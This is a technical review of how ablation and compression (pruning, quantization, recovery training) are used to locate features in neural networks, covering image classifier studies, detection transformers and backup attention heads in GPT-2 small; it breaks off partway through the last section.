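# Ablation and compression as tools for locating features in neural networks, and why features relocate after damage

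## What ablation and compression are, and what it means for a feature to move

An artificial neural network is a large numerical function whose settings come from training on examples. Ablation means disabling a chosen part of a trained network and measuring what changes. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks work inside, use it to find out what each part does. Compression means reducing the memory or computing time a network needs while losing little of its performance. Both practices damage a working network, so both give evidence about where it stores what it has learned. The evidence is indirect because some features stay in the same place after damage, some turn up elsewhere after further training, and sometimes the rest of the network compensates for a loss immediately.

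### Units and features

A neural network consists of layers, each made up of units that can be singled out individually. A unit multiplies the outputs of earlier units by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation. A unit can be a neuron or, in the convolutional networks common in image recognition, a filter (also called a channel), which applies the same small pattern of weights at every position in the image. Running an input through all the layers once is called a forward pass. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations vary with the input. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also contain attention heads, which are larger components that copy information from one position in the text to another.

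A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "dog head" or "place name". Only some features have a unit to themselves. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point to neurons in an image classifier that respond cleanly to curves, but add that such neurons seem rare in large language models. They treat a feature more generally as a direction in the space of activations. Suppose a layer has two units and "dog head" has the direction (0.6, 0.8). A dog head in the picture then adds 0.6 to the first unit's activation and 0.8 to the second's, so the feature is spread across both units.

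One unit can also carry several features. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to pass five features through only two dimensions. When the features were often present, the networks kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it causes interference. Because neighboring directions are 72 degrees apart, one feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 on each of its two neighbors. This interference is tolerable because rare features seldom occur together and the nonlinear function filters out small stray signals.

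The pentagon shows a problem with locating features by removing units. Suppose one of the five directions lines up with the first unit. Silencing that unit erases one feature, but it also shortens the other four, two of them to 95% of their length and two to 59%. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) make the general point in *Causal Abstraction* that an intervention that overwrites whole neurons cannot isolate a quantity spread over overlapping sets of them. Elhage and colleagues leave open how closely toy models resemble real ones. But Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights of a real but small language model, with 67 million parameters, into simple pieces and found that the pieces in the attention layers typically span several heads.

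### What an ablation measures

For a set S of units or larger components, the effect of ablating S is the performance of the intact network minus its performance without S:

effect(S) = P(intact) − P(without S)

P can be accuracy on a test, or any other score that rises as the network does better. If researchers measure error instead, they reverse the subtraction. In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky defined the "relevance" of a unit as the error without it minus the error with it. They also showed why reading the weights can't replace this measurement. In one tiny network, input A alone determined the right answer, while input B was only correlated with that answer. Training gave both sizeable weights, 3.15 for A and 1.23 for B, but removing B barely raised the error.

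Running the network "without S" requires choosing a replacement value for each removed unit's activation, because the rest of the network still uses it. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. Mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over a reference set of inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with the activation the unit had on a different input.

Suppose a unit's activation is 9 on half of all inputs and 11 on the other half, and the network's correct output is that number. If we measure performance as minus the average squared error, the intact network scores 0.

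- Zero ablation produces errors of 9 and 11. Their squares average 101, so the effect is 101.
- Mean ablation fixes the activation at 10. The output is always off by 1, and the effect is 1.
- Resample ablation draws the right value half the time and misses by 2 otherwise. The effect is 2.

Nearly all of the 101 comes from moving the unit away from its usual level of 10, which carries no information about the input. A unit stuck at 10 on every input would still score 100 under zero ablation, and 0 under the other two. Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, recommend setting activations to their average rather than to zero when testing whether a robot controller uses its memory, because the network may have learned only a constant offset.

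Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the harm ablation does into deletion, which removes information about the input, and spoofing, which inserts false information, so that later layers treat the input as a different one or fall into a state that never occurred in training. To keep spoofing low, they replace a component's activation with whichever constant does the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, the effect under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the zero-ablation effect, 33.0% of the mean-ablation effect and 17.7% of the resample effect. The standard methods remove no more information about the input than the optimal constant does, so their extra effect is all spoofing. Most of what they measured for a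 typical component on this task was therefore an artefact of the replacement value.

The choice between zero and mean ablation does not always matter much. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), disabled a random half of the attention neurons in the language model OPT 1.3B. Its accuracy at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) fell from 55.05% to 41.77% with zero ablation and to 42.39% with mean ablation. The difference between the two results is well within the noise. Most of these neurons have activations centered near zero, so the two interventions are almost the same. Resampling activations from random or machine-generated text lowered accuracy much further, to between 26% and 30%.

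With resampling, the choice of donor input also determines what the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Swapping activations between these prompts tests for components that handle the landmark. Components that register only that the sentence is in English, or that it states a fact, will show no effect, even if the model's output depends heavily on them.

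### What compression does to a network

Pruning removes weights or whole units judged unimportant. Unstructured pruning sets single weights to zero wherever they are. Structured pruning, as *Iterative Structured Pruning for Large Language Models with Multi-Domain Calibration* (2026) describes it, removes entire channels, neurons or attention heads, which keeps the layers regular and suits ordinary hardware. 2:4 sparsity, one of the five mainstream methods that *ACE-Compression* (2026) compares, is a compromise that keeps two weights in every consecutive group of four. Whether pruning removes units or single weights matters greatly for locating features. When a unit is removed, whatever it carried is either elsewhere or lost. A network with half its single weights set to zero may still have every unit in place, each computing from fewer inputs.

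Quantization stores weights with fewer bits. Four bits can represent 16 values. In the simplest scheme these are evenly spaced, say from −1 to 1, so a weight of 0.37 rounds to 0.33. This keeps every weight but slightly changes almost all of them. According to *SPQ* (2026), quantization after training can reduce weights to 4 to 8 bits without retraining.

Recovery training is further training of a damaged network to win back lost performance. It can be very brief. *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models* (2026) uses 200 steps on 256 short text samples, after pruning 30% or 50% of the weights or quantizing to 8 or 4 bits. In one variant, which *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) applies to pruned reasoning models, training changes only the surviving weights and keeps the removed ones at zero, so any function that returns must run through the surviving weights. The amount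 of rebuilding seems to depend on the damage. *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that for models compressed by up to 45%, 5% of the training data restored over 90% of the performance that the full dataset gave. Beyond 50%, the models needed all of the data. The paper interprets recovery after light pruning as realignment of the remaining weights, and recovery after heavy pruning as re-learning. It infers this from how much data recovery takes, which does not show which units do what afterwards.

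Compression and ablation both remove parts of a network, but for different purposes. An engineer compressing a network looks for parts that can be removed without hurting performance, and retrains the network if performance drops. A researcher uses ablation to learn what a part does, so a large effect is usually more informative than a small one. Retraining would undermine the experiment because it would change the network under study.

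Whether a compressed network "keeps its performance" also depends on the measure. In *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026), pruning cut a language model's accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8% when only its top-ranked answer counted, but the share of questions for which at least one of ten sampled answers was right fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. Many correct answers were ranked lower but not lost, so the first score alone would have suggested that the knowledge was gone.

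### A shared origin

The logic of ablation comes from neuroscience, where researchers infer what a brain region or cell does from what fails when it is damaged or silenced. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) point out in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* that silencing single neurons is technically hard in a brain, whereas in an artificial network anyone can disable any neuron and record exactly how all the others respond.

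Mozer and Smolensky used one procedure for both purposes. They trained a network, removed the least relevant unit, retrained and repeated, partly to get a better network and partly to get one small enough to understand. A year later, Le Cun, Denker and Solla applied the idea to single weights in *Optimal Brain Damage*. They estimated the increase in error from deleting a weight u as hu²/2, where h measures the curvature of the error as u changes. In a network that read handwritten digits, they deleted up to 60% of about 2,600 adjustable weights and retrained, with almost no change in performance.

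Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, objected that this method often removes the wrong weights. Their alternative, Optimal Brain Surgeon, adjusts the remaining weights with each removal to compensate. Methods of this type are poor substitutes for ablation because the adjustments are calculated to mask the effects of the removal.

Le Cun and colleagues predicted the damage from deleting many weights by adding up the estimated damage from deleting each one alone. The sum matched the actual damage until about 30% of the weights were gone. After that it was too low, partly because it leaves out the combined effects of deleting several weights.

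### Two units, either of which suffices

Removing a unit can have no effect even if the unit detects the feature, because another unit may detect it too. Suppose units A and B both detect dog heads, and the network answers correctly if at least one of them is active. Removing either unit alone leaves performance at 100, but removing both drops it to 0. The two individual effects therefore add up to 0, while the joint effect is 100.

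The table sets this case beside two others, with the effect of each removal.

| Units removed | Either unit suffices | Both units are necessary | The units cancel each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| A and B | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The last column shows a case that Bushnaq and colleagues raise, in which two parts push the output in opposite directions, so that removing either one alone does harm but removing both does not. Finding no effect from removing a whole group therefore doesn't prove that its members are idle. The researchers' remedy is to test parts in many combinations, including ones that an optimizer selects to do as much damage as possible.

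Redundancy of the first sort occurs in trained language models. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), a study of networks with logic-like units, describes a unit that separates function words such as "the" from content words. Ablating it changed next-word prediction error by less than a thousandth of a nat. Removing the feature's direction from the whole layer's output, and so from every unit that carried it, increased prediction error 148 times as much as removing a random direction of equal size. The increase may still be small, since removing a random direction may have very little effect. Redundancy also makes one of Mozer and Smolensky's findings harder to interpret. They found that networks often still met the performance target after losing a unit, with no retraining, and concluded that the solution did not seem to be spread across all the units. A network that held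 its solution in duplicate would also have met the target.

Testing units in pairs would expose A and B, but Dai and colleagues note that the number of combinations grows very quickly. A layer of 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting instead from an input on which the function fails, and restoring one unit at a time from a run on which it works. Restoring either A or B brings the function back, so the first pass finds both. However, this method misses A and B when the function needs both of them.

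### Three things called "moving"

Researchers say that a feature or function has moved in at least three situations, and they have little in common.

Ablation can change the inputs to downstream components, and so their outputs, within the same forward pass and without any change to the weights. When the new outputs offset part of the loss, this is called self-repair. In the example of A and B, not even self-repair occurs, because B does exactly what it did before.

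Retraining changes the weights and may build the feature elsewhere. A unit that had nothing to do with dog heads can come to detect them, even though the original network did not necessarily contain a backup of the feature.

A feature can also appear to move because the measuring tool labels it differently, even though the network barely changes. Suppose a program names each unit after the concept it matches best, and a unit scores 0.41 for "dog head" and 0.40 for "fur". If mild quantization shifts those scores to 0.40 and 0.41, the program now labels the unit "fur", though the unit's behavior has hardly changed. Training a new sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations down into features, on the damaged model carries a similar risk.

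Persistence means that a feature is in the same unit before and after damage. Relocation is a stronger claim than "it is somewhere else now", and it needs a test. The one below is a homemade yardstick, not a standard from the literature:

1. The feature has left the old unit.
2. It is present in a unit that did not carry it before the damage.
3. The new unit now has a causal effect: ablating it in the damaged network harms performance that depends on the feature.

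If the damage deleted the old unit, the first condition holds automatically. After quantization or retraining, researchers have to measure whether it holds, and a changed label is not enough. The second condition requires a record of the new unit from before the damage, so researchers cannot establish it with data from the damaged network alone. A and B fail this second condition. Once A is gone, the effect of removing B rises from 0 to 100, which looks just like a function moving into B, but B had carried the feature all along.

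The third condition excludes units that respond to dog heads but that nothing later in the network uses. Redundancy is a problem here too. If retraining builds the feature in two new units, ablating only one may have no visible effect, so the experimenter has to ablate both together. Self-repair could in principle meet all three conditions, if a component starts to carry a signal that it did not carry in the intact network. Restoring the ablated part would immediately undo that change, whereas a feature that retraining has built into new weights would remain.

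## Removing units from image classifiers

Image classifiers suit ablation well because every test image has one right answer. An experimenter can remove a unit, run the test set again and count how many images in each class the network now gets wrong. Meyes, Lu and colleagues did this with two networks in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019). One was a digit classifier with 30 hidden units, small enough that they could remove units singly and in pairs. The other was VGG-19, a widely used photo classifier with thousands of filters, which they also retrained after damaging it.

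### Single units in a digit classifier

The digit classifier takes 28-by-28-pixel images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and passes them through hidden layers of 20 and 10 units to ten outputs, one per digit. After training on 60,000 images, the network classified 94.6% of 10,000 test images correctly, with accuracy ranging from 91.4% for 8s to 98.4% for 1s. Meyes and colleagues then removed the 20 units of the first hidden layer one at a time, without retraining, by setting each unit's incoming weights to zero. The network has no biases (constants added to a unit's input sum), so the removed unit always outputs 0, which is called zero ablation.

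| Unit removed | Overall accuracy lost (points) | Digits affected |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | 1, 4, 7 and 9 lose over 80 points each; 6 and 8 lose about 30 |
| 3 | 25.4 | Losses overall, but 5 gains 5.7 points |
| 20 | 14.6 | Mainly 1, 6 and 9 |
| 19 | 11.6 | Mostly 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 | Little change |

Unit 12 evidently responds to something that several digits share. A long upright stroke would fit 1, 4, 7 and 9, but that is a guess, because the experiment shows which digits the network recognizes less accurately without the unit, not what the unit detects. Unit 19 is easier to describe because removing it affects the 1s almost exclusively. Its overall score is lower partly because the 1s make up about a ninth of the test images, so removing a unit that affected only them could lower overall accuracy by at most about 11 percentage points.

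Removing unit 11, 13 or 18 had about as little effect as removing unit 6. Meyes and colleagues call these four the top candidates for pruning, which is reasonable as long as someone also tests the effect of removing them together.

Removing unit 3 surprisingly improved accuracy on the 5s. Meyes and colleagues suggest that training gives up a few digits to get many more right, and that removing the unit reverses part of this tradeoff. A simpler possibility is that the damaged network answers "5" more often, so it catches some 5s it used to miss but also mislabels many other digits as 5. Accuracy on the 5s alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because it doesn't count other digits mislabeled as 5.

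To see whether they could predict a unit's importance without removing it, Meyes and colleagues compared each unit's 784 incoming weights before and after training. They used the Mann-Whitney U test, which estimates how likely two sets of numbers are to come from the same distribution. The more the distribution had changed, the more accuracy fell when they removed the unit. This held on average across 400 units in 20 further networks. The weights of the four dispensable units had barely changed from their random starting values, so it makes sense that those units contributed little. But the test compares the weights as a whole. If training had only rearranged the same values among the pixels, the test would show no change, even though the unit might now respond to a definite shape.

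The size of a weight is a fairly weak guide to its importance. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, ranked individual weights, rather than units, by size and by how much accuracy fell without them. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by at most about 25%, compared with about 10% for unrelated rankings.

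### Removing two units at once

Meyes and colleagues also removed first-layer units in pairs and looked for images that the network still classified correctly after either single removal, but not after both. Units 4 and 16 showed the largest joint effect beyond the sum of their single effects. For more than half of all the 6s, the network failed only when units 12 and 19 were both removed. Removing a pair could also improve accuracy by more than the sum of the single gains. Accuracy on the 5s rose by 3.14 points without unit 5 and by 0.45 without unit 10, a sum of 3.59, but by 5.16 points without both.

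They attribute the excess losses to redundancy, as when either of two units suffices. But two units that detect different things can also produce this pattern. The network picks the digit with the highest output score. Suppose that "6" is the right answer for some image and leads by 10. One unit detects the closed loop and adds 6 to the lead, another detects the curved upstroke and also adds 6, and the remaining units subtract 2. Removing either unit leaves a lead of 4, so the answer stays right. Removing both leaves −2, so the answer is wrong. Accuracy falls only when both units are removed, just as it would if they were duplicates. The lead, however, falls by 6 when either unit is removed and by 12 when both are, so the effects are additive. Experimenters can therefore distinguish these cases if they record output scores and not just whether each answer is right.

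Larger networks provide more direct evidence of redundancy. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, ranked the 500 units in the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. They had to remove about 250 of the highest-ranked units before the network could no longer classify images, yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full performance. Such a layer can contain many different sets of units that are each enough to classify the images, so removing one unit will reveal little.

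### Removing filters from VGG-19 and retraining it

VGG-19 has 16 convolutional layers and three final layers that produce the classification. Meyes and colleagues used a version trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million training photos, which fall into 1,000 categories. In each convolutional layer, they removed groups of filters with similar weights, amounting to 1%, 5%, 10% or 25% of the layer, and used every filter once as the starting point for a group. Grouping similar filters is a sensible way to catch duplicates, but it misses filters that produce the same result with different weights.

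Two of the later layers, 33 and 46 (counting auxiliary operations), mattered most. Removing 25% of the filters instead of 10% did much more damage in layers 7, 17 and 20, but hardly any more in layer 40. Meyes and colleagues think that other filters, in layer 40 or elsewhere, may duplicate its features. The ranking of layers also varied with the category of photo, and some removals slightly improved accuracy.

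For the recovery training, they damaged layer 33 or layer 46, froze the layers before it and retrained the rest. They measured top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct category is among the network's five best guesses. After they removed 25% of the filters, accuracy returned to within 1 point of the original in one epoch, a single pass through the training photos. In layer 46, the initial loss varied by up to 30 points depending on which filters they had removed, but its size made little difference to the recovery.

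They then alternated damage and retraining. Each round removed a random 25% of the layer's original filters, some of which earlier rounds had already removed. On average, the share surviving after n rounds is 0.75ⁿ, or 24% after five rounds and 18% after six. With about 80% gone, top-5 accuracy still recovered to within 4 points. However, the network had retrained between rounds, so removing 80% in a single step might do more lasting harm.

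The study measured recovered accuracy and did not track which filters, if any, took over the lost features. Surviving filters in the damaged layer may have learned to detect them, which would be relocation. Later layers may instead have learned to make better use of what those filters already detected. Or the network may have started relying on different evidence, such as recognizing a dog by its fur after losing a detector for dog heads. Meyes and colleagues also don't state whether they held the removed filters at zero during retraining. If they did not, some features could have re-formed in the removed filters. Later retraining studies have looked for where the lost function moved.

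Retraining doesn't always restore accuracy. Chen and colleagues removed the largest 10% of individual weights from their classifiers, kept them at zero and retrained, but accuracy stayed 10–20% below the baseline. They traced the lasting damage to a narrow band around the largest 0.1%. Networks that lost other bands of large weights recovered almost fully. Removing scattered weights differs from removing filters, so this doesn't contradict the VGG-19 result, but it suggests that the number of parts removed is a poor measure of how replaceable they are.

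### Are readable units the important ones?

Unit 19 in the digit classifier was easy to describe but less important overall than unit 12, which was harder to interpret. Meyes and colleagues connected this to an argument that had started a year earlier. Researchers had highlighted units with a clear meaning, such as units active only for cats, and it was natural to suppose that a network depends especially on them.

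Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested that assumption. They gave each unit a class selectivity score:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation over all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit active for only one class scores 1, and a unit equally active for every class scores 0.

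They then removed units one at a time from three networks, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If selective units were more important, removing them should have done more damage. In the MNIST network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Early layers produced most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In a plain-language account, *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) concluded that "cat neurons" were no more important than confusing ones.

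Morcos and colleagues also tested how much networks rely on single units. They shuffled some of the labels in the training data, so that a network could learn those examples only by memorizing them. As more units were removed at random, these networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 images with unshuffled labels, the five that did best on new images lost less accuracy when units were removed than the five that did worst.

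Morcos and colleagues removed units by setting their activations to 0, because setting them to the average did more damage. Li and Janson found the reverse in GPT-2 small, so neither replacement value is safe for every network. The average may have done more damage in the image classifiers because their units often output 0. Later layers therefore receive 0s regularly, while a filter stuck at its average would be unusual.

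Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied within months in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They removed units from two photo classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet18, and measured the drop in accuracy for each class separately. In an AlexNet trained to recognize 365 kinds of scene, one unit responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on "youth hostel" by 23 points and on "bedroom" by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

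Both results can be right because overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies when every class has the same number of test images. A loss of 23 points on one class out of 365 lowers the average by 23/365, or 0.06 points. Adding the 15-point loss for "bedroom" brings this to 0.10. Even losing a class completely would lower overall accuracy by less than 0.3 points. Morcos and colleagues found that selective units matter no more to the average than other units do. Zhou and colleagues confirmed this, and also found that a unit's selectivity predicts how badly its removal hurts the class that suffers most.

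When a unit is removed, one of the 365 classes will always do worst, even if only by chance. To check for this, Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, each spread over many units, and found that the worst-hit class was hurt less. They also trained a simple program on the units of three networks to predict, from what a unit responds to, which class its removal would hurt most. In two other networks, the program was right for about 39% of units, compared with 0.3% expected from random guessing. What a unit responds to is therefore some evidence of what the network uses it for, but far from conclusive.

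Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, went further and tested whether a few units are also sufficient for a class. They used VGG-16, again trained on 365 scene categories, and measured how well it told one class from all the others, where guessing scores 50%. For "ski resort" the intact network scored 81.4%. They ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer on training images and measured the effects on separate images, which guards against counting units that ranked high by chance.

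| Units removed from the layer | "Ski resort" against the rest | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for "ski resort" | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern held for the other classes too. On average, removing a class's 20 most important units reduced its accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points. Together, these results are much stronger evidence of location than a single removal, because they show that the same small set is both necessary and nearly sufficient. But the four most important units for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, and none was specific to ski resorts. The experiment locates a set of component features, some of which the network also uses for other classes.

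Amjad and colleagues offer a further reason why selectivity can look unimportant. In the digit networks they studied, deeper layers had more selective units and more redundancy. Removing the least selective units from the whole network therefore mostly destroyed the first layer, which every later unit depends on. Within a single layer, removing the more selective units usually did more harm. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, where a relationship that holds within each group vanishes or reverses when the groups are combined. Combining layers can't be the whole explanation, though, because Morcos and colleagues also looked at layers separately and found no positive link between selectivity and importance. Amjad and colleagues removed many units at once, which exposes redundancy that single removals miss. They also found only a weak link in networks with batch normalization, a training technique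 that rescales activations. Morcos and colleagues used this technique in their convolutional networks.

The first study led Barrett and colleagues to ask what predicts importance if selectivity doesn't. As a partial answer, Zhou and colleagues found that the summed size of a filter's weights predicted both the overall loss and the worst class loss. Weight size therefore seems informative for whole filters, despite the poor overlap that Chen and colleagues found for single weights.

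Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful* that ablation can't test whether a network that relies on selective units needed to learn them, because it removes a unit from a network whose other units learned to work with it. They therefore added a penalty for selectivity during training. In ResNet18, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. In a smaller network, they cut selectivity by a factor of about 20, and accuracy fell by about 2 points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy. The networks did not appear to have hidden the selectivity in combinations of units, since even the most selective combination became less selective. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes that class selectivity may mislead anyone trying to understand how networks function.

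A feature's location depends on the particular trained network, and the training method can change it. A network may have been able to learn without a bed unit, but the AlexNet that Zhou and colleagues studied learned one and recognizes bedrooms badly when it is removed. When they trained AlexNet with dropout in its last convolutional layer, randomly silencing half of the filters at each step, no single unit in that layer mattered much to any class. But removing single units from the layer before it did more damage than in the ordinary network.

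### Groups of units with similar roles

If single units are often too small to capture a function, groups of units may capture it better. In *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018) looked for such groups in a network that steers a robot, which has to guide a metal loop along a bent wire without touching it. They trained the network from scratch five times, divided its second-to-last layer into ten groups of neighboring units and silenced one group at a time. For 24 images of wires, they recorded how each removal changed the sideways movement and rotation, which gave 48 numbers per group.

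A clustering program sorted the 50 groups into six types, such as groups whose removal pushed the robot to the right. Every type included groups from at least four of the five networks, and no single removal left the robot unable to make a particular movement. Lillian and colleagues see both specialized regions and resistance to damage in these results, as in a brain. The evidence that the types recur across networks is thin, because assigning the 50 groups to six clusters at random would mix the networks about equally well. The argument therefore depends on how clearly the clusters separate, and their separation score was a modest 0.309 on a scale from −1 to 1.

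Removing a group also shifted the robot's movement in the same direction regardless of the image. Zero ablation would cause this shift if the group mostly contributed a constant amount to the movement. Dai and colleagues avoid this problem by using the average instead of zero. Lillian and colleagues call for finer divisions and larger datasets.

Grouping units by position assumes that neighbors do similar things. In a follow-up, *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) grouped units by behavior instead. They trained three networks of the same small design, one each on MNIST digits, cursive Japanese characters and pictures of clothing. Each network had three convolutional layers of 64 filters, followed by two layers of 512 neurons. The networks reached 99.0%, 95.3% and 91.2% accuracy, respectively. The researchers then mapped all units by their responses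 to nearly 10,000 test images, placing units with similar responses close together.

Meyes and colleagues marked the units on this map by how active they were for a class, how selective they were for it, and how much worse the network recognized the class without them. Each measure produced different clusters. The most selective units for trousers, for example, were not necessarily the most active ones for images of trousers. The number of units also differed between classes. In the clothing network, almost three times as many units had their strongest effect on trousers as on the class used for comparison. They conclude that no single measure is enough to describe a unit's role. "The trouser units" could therefore mean either the units that respond to trousers or the ones the network needs to recognize them.

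Removing larger groups of units also affected classes unevenly. Removing 10–40% of a layer's units had only marginal effects on all three networks, so Meyes and colleagues concentrated on removing half. In the first convolutional layer of the character network, this lowered accuracy by 30.9 points on one character class and by only 0.4 on another. The less affected class may need fewer units or have more duplicates of them. Accuracy alone doesn't show which explanation is right, as they acknowledge for a similar contrast in the digit network.

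### Detection transformers

Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, extended this work from classifiers to transformers that draw a box around each object in a photo and name it. They compared three designs: the original detection transformer (DETR), a successor called Deformable DETR, and DINO, which builds on both. In each, an encoder processes the image and a decoder turns the result into boxes and labels. The decoder starts from a set of learned vectors called queries.

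Random portions of the attention weights or query values, from 5% to 50%, were set to zero, and each test was repeated with 100 random selections. None of the damaged models was trained further. Box overlap measured how well the boxes fit, and the F1 score measured how well the labels matched.

| Model | Box overlap, intact | F1, intact | After zeroing 50% of encoder attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
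| DETR | 70.4% | 85.2% | Overlap falls 39 points, F1 falls 29 |
| Deformable DETR | 74.0% | 85.7% | About half the damage seen in DETR |
| DINO | 81.3% | 84.9% | Minor losses |

The position of the damage mattered as much as its amount. In DETR, zeroing half of the weights that bring image information into the decoder reduced overlap by 26 points, though F1 stayed stable until the last step, when the share removed reached half. Zeroing half of the query values reduced overlap by up to 9 points and F1 by about 5. Damaging the attention weights that relate the decoder's queries to one another had little effect. Some removals raised F1 while the boxes got worse. The increase might reflect better labeling, or a change in which objects the model finds, because the score leaves out detections that match no real object.

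Hütten and colleagues attribute DINO's resilience to a training rule that links neighboring decoder blocks, which they think spreads knowledge across them. When they zeroed 30% of the attention weights in one block at a time, DINO lost almost nothing, while Deformable DETR lost 3.6 points of overlap from damage to its last encoder block. The explanation is plausible, but the three designs differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this rule.

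Removing all of DINO's content queries, the part of the queries that doesn't encode position, changed overlap by only 0.03 points and raised F1 by 1.15. DINO trained without learnable content queries had a higher F1 and an overlap of 81.1%, compared with 81.6% with them. Hütten and colleagues infer that DINO's encoder performs the function that these queries perform in older designs. This is a difference between architectures, not a function relocating within a trained network after damage.

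### From a drop in accuracy to a location

If removing a unit lowers accuracy, the network was using that unit's output to classify the images it now gets wrong. To identify the feature, researchers need separate evidence of what activates the unit, as with the bed unit. Even then, the unit may only be passing along a signal that other units computed. Meyes and colleagues noted in a 2020 study that removing one unit doesn't show whether it is important by itself or is one link in an important path.

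After removing half of the first convolutional layer from their character network, they mapped the test images by the activations in each later layer and counted how many of each image's six nearest neighbors belonged to its own class. The count hardly changed in the intermediate layers. It fell only in the output layer, where the images that the network now got wrong no longer formed separate clusters. Much of the information needed to tell the characters apart therefore seems to have survived the damage, at least as far as a two-dimensional map can show, but the remaining weights, trained on undamaged activations, no longer turned it into the right answer. Retraining may partly adjust how later layers use features that were never lost, which would help explain how a network can recover quickly.

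Removing a unit can greatly reduce accuracy even if the unit carries no information about the class by itself. Amjad and colleagues describe two units that are each either on or off, with the class depending on whether exactly one of them is on. Each unit is on equally often for both classes, so only the combination of the two activations indicates the class. If the two classes are equally common and the network always answers correctly, silencing either unit reduces accuracy from 100% to 50%, the level of guessing.

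## Backup attention heads that act when others are removed

Redundancy helps image classifiers keep their accuracy after losing units. Language models also show self-repair, in which the remaining components change their outputs and offset part of the damage. The best-studied case is a group of attention heads in GPT-2 small that copy a person's name to the end of a sentence.

### The residual stream and the Mary-and-John task

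At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a running total called the residual stream. Every attention head computes an output from the current total and adds it in. So does every MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, a layer of ordinary neurons that follows the attention heads. After the last layer, the model rescales the total and converts it into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next. Because the components' outputs are added together, researchers can calculate how much each one adds directly to any token's logit, as long as they hold the rescaling fixed.

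In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because the right answer, "Mary", is the indirect object. They measured performance by the margin, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, the margin averaged 3.56 and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

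GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Wang and colleagues traced the task to a circuit of 26 heads, a circuit being a subnetwork responsible for a behavior. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others, the S-inhibition heads (S for subject), use this information to steer later heads away from "John". Three name-mover heads, labeled 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 by layer and then head, attend mainly to "Mary". They take most of their input from that position and copy the name to the output. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, counteract the name movers by lowering the logit of the name they attend to.

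### Eight backup heads

To check for name movers they had missed, Wang and colleagues removed all three known ones at once. They used mean ablation, taking the averages from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. The margin fell by only 5%. Other heads, most of which had contributed little before, now supplied the name.

Wang and colleagues labeled eight of these heads "backup name movers". Four behave much like the original three. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, one prefers the first "John", and one attends to the second "John". The count depends on a 2% cutoff in effect size, which they describe as arbitrary.

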